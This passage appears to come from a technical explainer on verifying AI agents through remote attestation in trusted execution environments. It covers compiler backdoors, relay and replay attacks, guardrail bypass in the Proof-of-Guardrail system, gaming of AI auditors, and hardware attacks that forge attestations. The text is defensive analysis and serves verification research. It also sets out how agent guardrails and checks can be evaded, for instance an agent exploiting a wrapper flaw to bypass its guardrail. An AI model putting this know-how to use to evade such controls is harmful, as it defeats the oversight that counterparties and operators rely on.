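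In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would extend to Google's data centres, running on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple promised to publish all binaries there too, and to keep a ledger of the hardware. It said the extension would move gradually towards full protections during the summer preview, and that it would give details of the research programme later in the year.

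### What the measurement leaves out

The platforms differ in what they isolate and measure. SGX protects part of a single program's memory, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are also virtual machines, but they rely on Amazon's hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, rather than a processor feature.

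| Platform | The launch measurement covers | Extra hashes can go into |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel SGX | the loaded program image (MRENCLAVE) | a free field in the report |
| Intel TDX | the machine's initial memory (MRTD) | four run-time registers, a configuration field, a free field |
| AMD SEV-SNP | the machine's initial memory (MEASUREMENT) | a configuration field, a free field |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | the image, with separate registers for the kernel and the application | further registers, a free field |

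A virtual machine's initial memory may contain little more than the firmware that starts it. In that case, the launch measurement does not cover anything that loads later, including the declared program, unless measured code checks it.

Prompts and model weights can be an *unmeasured part* too, like the prompt that A's operator edited. The simplest defence is to put prompts and settings inside the image, so that any edit changes the measurement. For files too large for that, such as model weights, the operator can write the expected hash into the wrapper:

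```
data = load("weights")
if hash(data) != EXPECTED_HASH:
    stop
run_model(data)
```

The measurement covers this code, including the expected hash, so B can work out which weights the wrapper will accept. The wrapper must use the copy it has hashed. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads the file again, the operator can swap the file in between.

Alternatively, the measured program hashes whatever it has loaded and puts the result in the signed report for B to compare. Imamura gives the example of an inference server with public code and private weights. The verifier trusts the hash of the weights because it has read the server code that computes the hash.

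Containers, which package an application with the files it needs, can use the configuration field. At launch, the host stores the hash of a policy in that field, and the policy lists the permitted container images by hash. A small program inside the virtual machine does not start a container until it has checked the policy against that hash. B then has to compare the hash of the policy, the image hashes in the policy, and the launch measurement, which shows that the small program is present.

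Code that arrives after launch, such as a plug-in or an update, is harder to cover. One option is to give the image no means of loading any. Another is a running record. Linux has a subsystem that hashes each file the machine opens, under a chosen policy, and adds the result to a log and to a register that software can extend but not set:

```
new register = H(old register ‖ H(file))
```

The register's final value depends on every file and on their order, and the platform signs that value. The log can sit on an untrusted disk because B recalculates the value from the log's entries and compares the result with the signed one. B then checks each file's hash against a list of acceptable hashes. Without such a record, a change to even an ordinary shared library can go unnoticed because, as Imamura observes, someone can replace a library installed in the environment without changing the application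 that uses it.

These checks don't cover a component that runs on someone else's computer. Nous Research describes TEE_HEE, an AI agent with its own X account. Anyone is supposed to be able to rebuild its published code and compare the result with the attested measurement. The agent's loop and memory run inside a TEE, but its language model runs through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to models, and the developers say they simply trust OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. If CliqueBot asked a remote model for permission before paying, whoever controlled that model could stop the payment without changing any hash. A's operator could run the model in an attested environment too, or leave it out of the decision, as the original CliqueBot does.

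### A compiler that adds its own code

Even a perfect rebuild relies on the compiler. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler he had modified to recognize the source of the Unix login program and add a back door that accepted a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this modification, so he added a second one that inserted both modifications whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, he could restore the clean source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the existing compiler produced another compiler with both modifications, although the back door no longer appeared in any source code.

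A compiler doctored in this way could recognize CliqueBot and compile it into a program that always defects. If B rebuilt CliqueBot with the same compiler, B would get the same doctored program, and the measurements would match. To exploit this, A's operator must get B to use the doctored compiler. That is difficult with a popular compiler but easy if the published instructions call for an obscure one, so B should be suspicious of a declared program that needs unusual tools.

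B can also test a compiler with diverse double-compiling. B compiles the compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the compiler builds reproducibly and neither compiler contains a hidden modification, the final file is identical to the original compiler. A hidden modification in only one of them would make the files differ.

An *attested build* runs inside a TEE. In a design by Hugenroth and colleagues, which *Kettle* (2026) builds on, a protected program inside the TEE records the hash of the source before the build starts, runs the build in a sandbox, and records the output. The platform signs this record, and B checks the signature and the hashes instead of rebuilding the program. This also works for programs without reproducible builds, which most programs lack.

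Attested builds only partly answer Thompson. They stop an operator from secretly using its own doctored compiler, because the evidence identifies the build environment. But if the compiler in that environment is doctored, the evidence will still certify its output. Imamura accepts this and requires the build environment to be open to public inspection, so that outsiders can find such a compiler. B must also be able to get a reference value for the builder, or B faces the original problem again with the builder. *Kettle* deals with that by making its own releases reproducible.

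*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) considers cryptographic proofs that a specific compiler turned a given source into a given binary, which would remove the need to trust the TEE. Imamura considers current general-purpose proof systems impractical for work as heavy as a software build, though they might be feasible for a twenty-line wrapper. Such a proof doesn't help against Thompson's attack either, because it would still be valid if the compiler had been doctored.

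### A correct match for a bad program

If the hashes match and the compiler is honest, B knows which program the machine loaded. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a "(correctly constructed)" program does what it is told. The condition in brackets is important because a CliqueBot with a concealed branch also has a valid reference value, so matching hashes don't rule out such a branch.

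Attestation also confirms a program with an accidental flaw as readily as a sound one. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Sentry, 2026) reports that a Sentry researcher found a path traversal bug in the code of Apple's Private Cloud Compute. This type of flaw lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use.

B therefore has to read the program, test it or find a proof about it. Tests will almost certainly miss a branch that runs only for one particular 20-character invoice number. A formal proof would catch it if someone specified the right property to prove, but a proof about the source code also relies on the compiler to translate that code correctly.

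Proofs about the compiled file avoid the last problem. *AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that produces them. An untrusted tool annotates the machine code with claims about what each instruction does. A small checker inside a TEE tests these claims against the meaning of the instructions and generates the logical conditions that must hold for the program to obey a chosen security policy. The service offers a bounty to anyone who can show that a condition fails, and records the outcome on a blockchain, where the public can audit it. The service relies on enough honest and capable people looking for bugs.

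One of the two implemented policies confines a piece of code to its own region of memory. This is useful when a wrapper shares a process with less trustworthy components, but it doesn't establish that the wrapper pays when it should. Establishing that would require formalizing the promise itself.

### Code that the counterpart may not see

Operators publish the declared program but often want to keep the rest of the system private, such as the learned policy's weights, its prompts or their own business logic. B can't compute a reference value for private code, and a match with the developer's value shows only that code with that hash is running. If the hash stays the same, B can tell that the code hasn't changed, but not whether it was sound to begin with.

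Imamura proposes *attestable audits*, which run an audit of the private code inside a TEE. The developer submits the source to an attested builder and to an attested auditor, each of which issues a signed certificate. B combines these with a report from the machine that is now running:

```
build certificate:  source hash h, build settings c → program m
audit certificate:  source hash h, build settings c → result v
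live report:        the machine is running program m
```

If h, c and m agree across the three, the running program came from source code that produced the audit result v. If an operator has an honest program audited and then runs another, the comparison of m fails. B sees only hashes and the audit's settings and result. The builder and the auditor must be public so that B can compute their reference values. The audit can be a security scan, a review by an AI model or a check of a formal proof, and a developer can keep the proof private too.

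The developer can run many audits and show B only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that the relying party prescribe the audit's configuration. The developer can still repeat the prescribed audit, though. If an AI auditor misses a certain back door one time in ten, independently on each run, a developer who runs it 22 times has about a 90% chance of at least one clean result. Because the auditor is public, the developer can also test different ways of hiding the back door until one passes. The chance f that a false declaration passes could then be close to 1. Formal proofs are much safer, since repeated attempts don't make a false theorem provable in a sound system.

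For A and B, the most valuable audit would show that the private code cannot reach the payment key, so the public wrapper makes the decision. One audit Imamura lists as possible is taint analysis, which traces how data flows through a program and could look for a route to the key. His prototype so far is much simpler. Inside SGX, it checks a Python script's syntax and runs Bandit, a scanner for common security mistakes, on it. The prototype issues the audit certificate but does not carry out the rest of the chain. Bandit looks for known dangerous patterns, so it would probably pass a CliqueBot that defects on payments above 10,000.

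## Checking a remote attestation step by step

B has rebuilt CliqueBot and holds its reference value. Remote attestation is meant to show that the signed report from A's machine is genuine, current and about the program that B is dealing with.

### What a TEE isolates and who signs for it

In a TEE, the processor blocks outside access to protected regions of a computer's main memory, and many designs also encrypt the contents of those regions, as Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026). This keeps out even the operating system, so A's operator can't get in with administrator rights. The operator still controls the power supply, the disk and the network, and every message to or from CliqueBot passes through software that the operator runs.

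On Intel and AMD machines, the platform signs its reports with an *attestation key* derived from a secret in the hardware, and the vendor issues a certificate for the key. The operator owns the machine but should not be able to extract the key. Some operators can, and the next section covers forged reports. For Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's infrastructure signs the reports and Amazon issues the certificates. B therefore trusts the signer instead of A's operator, which helps only if they are separate parties. If Amazon were A's operator, B would still be trusting the operator.

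*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an informational Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in such an exchange. The *attester* produces the evidence. The *verifier* appraises it using reference values and the vendor's endorsements. The *relying party* decides what to do based on the verifier's result. Here, A's machine is the attester and B is the relying party.

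B can act as the verifier itself or leave that job to someone else. In the *background-check model*, B forwards A's evidence to a verifier and gets a verdict back. In the *passport model*, A obtains a signed verdict once and shows it to multiple relying parties. Either way, B has to trust the verifier, so B should choose it. If A's operator runs the verifier, its verdict is no more trustworthy than the operator's own claim. In the passport model, B also needs to know how old the verdict is.

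### The six steps

Suppose B does its own verifying. B has sent A the text x of its program, and A's CliqueBot has answered r, either "cooperate" or "defect". B then proceeds as follows:

```
1. send A a new random number n
2. receive a signed document; reject if the signature fails
3. reject if the certificates do not lead to the vendor's root key
4. reject if the firmware has known security holes
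5. reject if the measurement differs from the reference value
6. reject if the attached data differ from hash(n, x, r)
```

The random number n is called a *nonce*, and it has to be unpredictable. Without it, A's operator could run CliqueBot in a TEE, let it answer "cooperate" to B's text, keep the signed document and then load an always-defecting program. B would accept every *replay* of the old document until the firmware went out of date. Because B's nonce is unpredictable, a signed document that includes it must have been signed after B chose it.

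A signed timestamp could do the same job, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no clock of their own, and the operator can set any clock outside the TEE. They also describe a method for large groups, in which a distributor regularly broadcasts a new identifier for everyone to include in their documents. This saves an exchange of messages, but an attacker who delays the broadcasts to B can pass off old evidence as new. With any of these methods, a value in the document, such as a hash of the prompt that the wrapper took at start-up, can be much older than the signature.

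The document in step 2 contains the measurement, the firmware version, the attached data and often an identifier for the chip. If B doesn't check the signature, A's operator can put CliqueBot's measurement in a document it wrote itself.

In step 3, B follows the certificates from the attestation key up to the vendor's root key, because A's operator could have generated a key pair, signed a made-up document with the private key and enclosed the public key, and the signature would still be valid. B must have obtained the root key independently, or the operator could invent the whole chain. B also needs to check whether the vendor has revoked any of the certificates. Otherwise, someone who has extracted a key from one machine could sign documents for any program, and B would accept them even after the vendor had revoked the key's certificate.

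Step 4 concerns genuine machines with outdated firmware. If B ignores the version, A's operator can keep firmware with a published hole, attest CliqueBot, and then use the hole to alter CliqueBot in memory. Sakurai notes that attestation keys change with every firmware update, which makes it harder for an outdated machine to pass as a patched one. B should also reject a TEE in debug mode, because the host can read and change its memory. When a vendor announces a hole, many honest operators will fail this step until they install the patch, so B should decide in advance how many days to give them.

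If B skips step 5, A's operator can run an always-defecting program in a genuine, fully patched TEE. The attestation document will contain the correct measurement of that program, but B won't notice that it isn't the declared one. On Nitro Enclaves, B needs to compare the kernel's register as well as the application's, or the operator could run the application on a modified kernel.

Step 6 depends on step 5 because the program supplies the attached data and the platform signs it without interpreting it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AMD's SEV-SNP. An always-defecting program could attach the hash of a conversation that never happened. B relies on having read CliqueBot's source and confirmed its measurement to know that the attached hash covers the text CliqueBot received and the answer it gave.

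If the hash leaves out r, the operator can run CliqueBot to get a valid document and then send B a different answer. If the hash leaves out x, the operator can give CliqueBot a copy of B's program with one extra space. CliqueBot finds that the texts differ and correctly answers "defect", and the operator passes this genuine answer to B as the response to B's actual program.

### Documents relayed from another genuine machine

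Checking a machine once and then exchanging many messages with it is often more convenient than attaching a document to every message, but it allows a *relay*. Suppose A's operator has two genuine machines. One runs CliqueBot and is idle, and the other runs an always-defecting program and answers B. When B sends n, the defecting machine passes it to the idle one and gives B the resulting document. The nonce, signature, certificates, firmware and measurement all pass B's checks, so B continues exchanging messages with the defecting machine.

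The defence is *channel binding*, which ensures that B is communicating with the party that went through attestation, as *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) explains. For example, CliqueBot can generate a key pair inside its TEE and attach a hash of n and the public key to its attestation. B then accepts only messages whose signatures match that key. The defecting machine can still forward CliqueBot's messages, but B will reject any it writes itself.

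B may also care which machine produced the document. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the chip's unique identifier, and B compares it with the identifier in the verified evidence. If the document was relayed from a machine outside the organisation, the identifiers don't match. This comparison added about five milliseconds to verification in Sakurai's tests.

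Most software communicates over TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues observe in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (2026) that TLS authenticates a peer's network identifiers but gives no assurance about its software and hardware. Engineers have therefore tried to build attestation into TLS. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) put the binding information into the certificate the server presents during the *handshake*, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Later systems tied the evidence to a temporary key the server makes for the handshake.

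Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, was vulnerable to relay attacks in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, according to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697* reports that the attestation evidence covered the temporary key but not the TLS channel. An attacker who extracted the key could therefore take over the session, and the client would accept the connection without knowing who was at the other end.

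Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a tool that searches protocol models for attacks, to analyse seven ways of binding evidence during the handshake. They concluded that all seven are insecure and advise developers to attest after the handshake instead. In the sequence that Sardar (2026) presented at an IETF meeting, the two sides complete an ordinary handshake. The client then sends a request over the connection, the server replies with an authenticator that includes the evidence, and the client validates both.

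Their document is an individual draft without the IETF's endorsement, and in it they argue for their own findings. The attacks require the temporary private key, which should never leave the TEE. But a key can leak through a software flaw, or an attacker can guess it if it was generated from poor random numbers. The draft cites a fault that could make some AMD processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success. Vendors have taken the findings seriously. Privasys, one of the affected companies, moved two of its products to attestation after the handshake in September 2026.

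*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a way to bind evidence to a TLS connection without changing the application. The evidence includes a hash that covers the temporary public value the server sent in the client's connection. The client recomputes the hash from what it received, so evidence for another connection fails the check. Because the value is public, this method too depends on the private half staying inside the TEE.

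B can avoid most of these difficulties because the answer it needs is a single short message. CliqueBot can attach the message's hash directly, as in step 6, and it doesn't matter which connection carries the message.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a complete system that binds evidence to messages. The declared program contains a *guardrail*, a filter that checks what an agent receives and produces. A developer who offers a chat agent can claim to use a well-known guardrail but omit or weaken it without users being able to tell. The developer also wants to keep the agent itself private.

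The system puts the private agent inside a public wrapper that contains the guardrail and its settings:

1. The wrapper starts in an AWS Nitro Enclave, and the platform measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent as a secret input, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. A user sends a message x. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response r.
4. The wrapper asks the platform for a signed document that contains the measurement and the attached data Hash(x, r).
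5. The user checks Amazon's signature, compares the measurement with the reference value, and recomputes the hash from x and r.

The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on chat platforms, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The enclave holds a minimal Linux system and a start-up script. The script isolates the enclave from the network, sets up proxies for outside traffic and starts a local model server, which is the only language model available in the agent's settings. This server passes every input, tool call and output through the guardrail. The guardrails they used were Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a tool that extracts factual claims and checks them by searching the web.

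To test the verification, the researchers tampered with the system in three ways. Every attempt failed the check.

| What they changed | Detected | Check that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One line of the guardrail's code | 10 of 10 | Measurement |
| One random byte of the signed document | 100 of 100 | Signature |
| The response shown to the user | 100 of 100 | Hash of x and r |

This is what hashes and signatures should achieve, so the result mainly confirms that the researchers implemented the checks correctly. They did not try replaying an old document, relaying one from another machine or attacking the wrapper from inside.

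The enclave slowed the agent down by between a quarter and two fifths.

| Task | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Response, chat questions | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Response, factual questions | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

The times varied widely between messages, so the percentages are rough. Generating a document took another 98 milliseconds on average, and verifying it took the user about 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $138 for a 30-day month. A small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw cost $0.0104 an hour, or about $7.50 a month. The researchers attribute the difference to Nitro, which keeps the whole system in memory and so needs a larger machine. For an agent that handles payments, the delay from attestation is negligible, but the monthly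 cost could deter a small operator.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating the proof as a proof of safety. The private agent runs in the same enclave as the wrapper but is not included in the measurement. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent execute commands, the agent can bypass the guardrail without changing the attestation document. They suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the agent can still use whatever tools the wrapper allows.

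The guardrails also make mistakes. In the researchers' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content, and only 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. Loki caught 81% of false claims, and 71% of its flags were correct. A malicious developer can read the public guardrail and search for inputs that fool it. CliqueBot avoids this kind of error because it only compares two texts, but a wrapper that uses a language model to check whether an invoice is in order does not, and A's operator can look for invoices it misjudges.

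Users must also trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys, and they must trust the outside services that the wrapper calls. Both GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 ran on other companies' computers, so even the guardrail's verdict came from outside the enclave. The measured code fixes which service the wrapper calls and can check that it has reached the genuine one, so the developer can't redirect the calls. But users must still trust the service to run the right model, as with TEE_HEE's use of OpenRouter.

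In the chat version, the attached data include the response but not the user's message, and the paper describes no nonce. So a developer could get a signed document for the response "Yes, that is safe" to one question and show it to someone who asked another. A user can prevent this by asking the agent to repeat a random number in its answer, since the hash covers the answer. Users can also check the signing time in Nitro documents and reject old ones.

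In the researchers' sample conversation, the agent first gives a short summary that includes the line "tee_verified: true". Any agent can print that line, even one running outside an enclave. The user can check the claim only with the full document, which they get with a special command.

### When both agents attest

So far, only A has proved which program it runs. B's operator can still send CliqueBot's text while running a program that always defects, so one-way attestation doesn't protect an honest A from defection.

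In *mutual attestation*, each agent is both attester and verifier:

1. Each program, running in its own TEE, creates a nonce and a key pair, and sends the nonce and the public key to the other.
2. Each program asks its platform for a document with the hash of both nonces and both public keys as attached data.
3. Each program checks the other's document by the steps above.
4. Each program signs its decision with its private key.

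Birkholz and colleagues point out that one party usually has to send evidence to another that it doesn't yet trust. This is a minor problem for A and B because the program is public, but the attestation document also reveals the firmware version, which might help an attacker choose a method.

CliqueBot's rule then becomes:

```
if the other document passes every check
   and its measurement = my measurement:
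    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The program can't contain its own measurement, because adding the hash to the file would change the hash. It can read the measurement from a report its platform makes about it. If A uses an Intel machine and B an AMD one, the same source code produces different measurements. The two images can't contain each other's measurements either, because adding B's to A's image would change A's measurement, which B's image contains. Instead, both programs can load a list of the two measurements after launch and include the list's hash in their attached data, so each can confirm the other uses the same list.

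Mutual attestation comes close to providing the "valid copy" that the theorems about program equilibrium assume. CliqueBot compares its own measurement with the measurement of the program running on the other side, so a different program with CliqueBot's text attached no longer passes. Both operators then gain by loading the honest program, as long as the programs' decisions also determine the payments.

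B may not have a TEE. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes how a program in a TEE can check an ordinary client application using evidence from a TPM, a security chip found in many computers. The request for evidence has to pass through the client application, so a malicious client could forward it to an uncompromised machine and return that machine's evidence. *PRA-TLS* therefore requires the evidence to come from the intended machine and application. The design would let CliqueBot check B's program, though unlike a TEE, a TPM doesn't shield the program's memory from B's operator.

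### What a valid attestation rules out, and for how long

Suppose A's document passes all six steps, B computed the reference value from source, and the hardware is sound. The status of the second decision paths, five in all, is then as follows.

| Second decision path | After a valid attestation |
| --- | --- |
| Substitution | Excluded for the messages or keys that the document covers |
| Unmeasured part | Excluded only for what the measured code checks or locks out |
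| Outside route | Still open |
| Override | Changing the running program is excluded, but stopping or ignoring it is not |
| Concealed branch | Still open, because the measurement is the same either way |

The unmeasured part can include the agent's tools. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that acquires new tools while running, such as a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. Attestation alone doesn't reveal this, because the program's hash doesn't change. Zhou proposes a certificate that includes a hash of the agent's complete list of tools. Before each use of a credential, a checker compares that hash with a hash of the current list and denies access if they differ. For A, this would detect that a learned policy had acquired its own payment tool.

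The attestation document describes a single running program, so actions could still come from outside it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of an agent at once, so nobody can enforce a single instance without tying it to hardware. Even that would only limit copies of the agent, and other programs or people with access to the account could still act through it.

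An operator who can't alter a program can still stop it, ignore it or restart it from an old copy of its saved data. If a wrapper allows one payment a day and keeps its count on the operator's disk, the operator could restore a copy from before today's payment, and the wrapper would allow a second one. The wrapper can prevent this by keeping the count somewhere the operator can't roll it back.

How long the result holds depends on what the document covers. If it covers a message, it remains evidence of where that message came from, unless someone later discovers that the platform was already compromised at the time of signing. If it covers only the state of a machine, it can go out of date at once, because, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge, the state might change immediately after signing. They recommend that the relying party limit how old the document can be. B can do this with its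 own clock by accepting a decision only within, say, ten seconds of sending the nonce.

A's machine can produce an attestation document in a tenth of a second, so B can get a new one for each payment instead of relying on a check from that morning. Between checks, B can also use signatures from a key that CliqueBot generated in its TEE. If the measured code never saves or exports the key and accepts no updates, each new signature shows that the same running program is still deciding.

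## When the chip or its owner cannot be trusted

All of B's checks on an attestation document depend on the attestation key staying inside the chip. If A's operator has the key, the operator can write and sign a document that contains CliqueBot's measurement, B's nonce and the answer "cooperate". The document will pass all of B's checks, even though CliqueBot may not be running anywhere.

Since 2025, researchers have shown that a server's owner can obtain such a key, or forge reports in other ways, with cheap equipment.

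### What the attacks achieved

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes a TEE as a way to separate who runs a chip from who secures it. Three attacks published in September and October 2025 undermined that separation. Each used an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which only observes the traffic to memory, and then extended it to newer machines as TEE.fail. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which also interferes with the traffic.

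| Attack | Machines | Cost of equipment | What it gave the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, third-generation Xeon | under $1,000 | an attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | under €50 | on SGX, the power to read and change protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeons, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | under $1,000 | on Intel, an attestation key; on AMD, a program's signing keys |

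Earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could build its version from second-hand parts. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which an operator already has. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the WireTap attack took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

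The survey also reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX document with nonsensical measurements, and that it verified at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". The WireTap researchers used a forged document to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

Chuang and colleagues passed off an NVIDIA graphics chip's attestation from another computer as their own, then ran the work without TEE protection. They also attacked BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX, and showed that a malicious operator could trade ahead of users without being detected.

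If an operator holds an extracted key, the chance f that its false declaration passes is 1. Suppose B starts with p at 50% and thinks that one cheating operator in five has such a key, while the others can't fake anything. After a pass, p rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. That is enough if B would lose 7 points to a cheat, since the threshold is then 80%, but not if B would lose 17.

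The one-in-five guess should also rise with the stakes, because the operator pays for the equipment once and can then deceive every counterpart. A $1,000 equipment cost deters someone who hopes to steal $50 but not someone who handles thousands of payments.

### A threat model without the operator's hands

Neither Intel nor AMD treats vulnerability to these attacks as a defect. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by repeating its 2021 statement that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against attackers with physical access. It therefore did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

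This makes sense for the customers the vendors had in mind. A hospital that rents a server in a guarded building worries much more about other tenants, intruders and the provider's software than about a technician with a circuit board. The vendors also documented the limit in advance.

But A's operator uses attestation to prove something about itself, and may keep the machine on its own premises. It has unlimited physical access to that machine and a motive to tamper with it. Chuang and colleagues note that many applications adopt TEEs explicitly to avoid trusting the operator, and that many blockchain networks admitted any machine with a valid attestation, regardless of its location. For such users, the main attacker is an operator with physical access, which the threat model excludes.

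Vendors cannot easily fix the chips already in use. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypt to the same result. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from SGX on client hardware, taken to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine. An integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel does not claim that it stops an attacker who only observes.

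### New attacks in 2026

The WireTap researchers suggested several changes to the design, including faster memory buses, according to SecurityWeek. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026, *DDRop*) have since built an interposer that works at the full speed of DDR5, the current generation of server memory, and takes minutes to install. It drops writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if they were current. The encryption does not prevent this because old data still decrypt correctly.

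On Intel TDX, the researchers used DDRop to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost at under $200 and describes the impact on AMD SEV-SNP as more limited. Both vendors again replied that the attack is outside their threat models.

*Mior* (2026) is a software attack on AMD SEV-SNP that needs no equipment. A malicious host leaves critical memory protections uninitialized, and can then read and change a protected virtual machine or forge valid attestation reports. Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, reports that the attack requires control of the server's hypervisor and BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. The server's owner controls both, unlike a cloud tenant.

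Mior is also harder to dismiss than the physical attacks, because SEV-SNP is meant to keep out a malicious host. But vendors can usually fix software flaws with updates. B can then reject machines without the fix by checking their firmware version, though it has no similar test for an interposer.

Better hardware is some years off. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will end SGX after its next Xeon generation, for reasons other than security, and plans to improve TDX attestation but has given no date. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes chips with a layer of sensors that detects physical attacks. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. The chips are meant for specialized uses such as defence systems and data centre networking, and are not the server processors that run SEV-SNP. AMD also says that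 tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof.

### Accepting only machines in known data centres

B can require proof of where the machine is, because A's operator can't use an interposer on a server in a guarded building that the operator can't enter.

Ordinary attestation documents from Intel and AMD chips do not contain this information. The Ritual engineer gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so anyone can run it on a TDX server at home and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre.

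The alternatives differ in who vouches for the location:

- On AWS Nitro Enclaves, only Amazon can issue an attestation document, so a valid one implies that the program ran on Amazon's machines.
- Microsoft's Azure adds its own certificate chain to show that a machine runs in Azure. But the launch measurement then covers Microsoft's software layer, and B has to check A's program through further records that this layer manages.
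- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular chip. At the time of the survey, Intel had published the specification but not the tools.
- Proof of Cloud, an alliance that includes several blockchain projects, sends people to verify which provider holds a given machine.

Relying on a server's location means trusting the cloud provider. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, according to the survey, so an outsider is unlikely to reach a server. An insider might, and KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes for Battering RAM, an attack it says leaves no trace. The survey treats governments secretly compelling providers as a greater concern. For an ordinary payment between two agents, neither threat seems nearly as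 serious as an operator who keeps the server at home. But if A's operator is the cloud provider itself, knowing that the server is in the provider's data centre gives no assurance.

B also harms honest operators who own their hardware, because it excludes them. Every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them afterwards. Secret Network, for example, automatically admits machines hosted on Azure, but other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote. Human inspection can let smaller hosts back in, but it doesn't scale because someone has to inspect every processor.

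### Revoking keys

Revoking the certificate of an extracted key works only if someone notices the theft. Researchers tell the vendor which key they extracted, but A's operator would keep quiet, and a signature forged with the key is mathematically identical to an honest one.

After a suspected break-in, a hosting company can recover a server by doing a factory reset of its SGX identity. The chip gets a new platform identifier and must be endorsed again. Endorsements of the old identifier lapse, so a counterpart that requires a current endorsement will reject forgeries made under the old identity. The reset does little against a malicious operator, because the hardware remains permanently vulnerable and the operator can extract the new key as well.

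Revoking every vulnerable chip model would close that gap but leave B almost no machines to accept, because Chuang and colleagues found that their attacks affect nearly all server TEEs on the market.

### Requiring several vendors

B can ask A to run CliqueBot on an Intel machine and in a Nitro Enclave, and pay only if both attest the same answer. If B thinks each has a 5% chance of being compromised, and the two are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25%.

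The independence comes from having different operators, not different chip vendors. If A's operator owns both an Intel server and an AMD server, it can attack both. If the servers have separate operators, A's operator would need an accomplice. According to the survey, the same is true of integrity in general, because when several operators run the same work, one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong result.

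Giving each machine a copy of the payment key makes the key easier to steal, because a thief needs to break only one of them. Splitting the key so that the machines must sign together avoids this, but makes the system slower and generates more network traffic.

The redundancy also gives B more false alarms. If an honest machine fails its check 1% of the time, an honest A with two machines fails about 2% of the time. B has to compute a reference value for each platform, too.

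### Running the program again

B can check A's output instead of trusting A's chip. In *re-execution*, a second party runs the declared program on the same inputs and compares the results.

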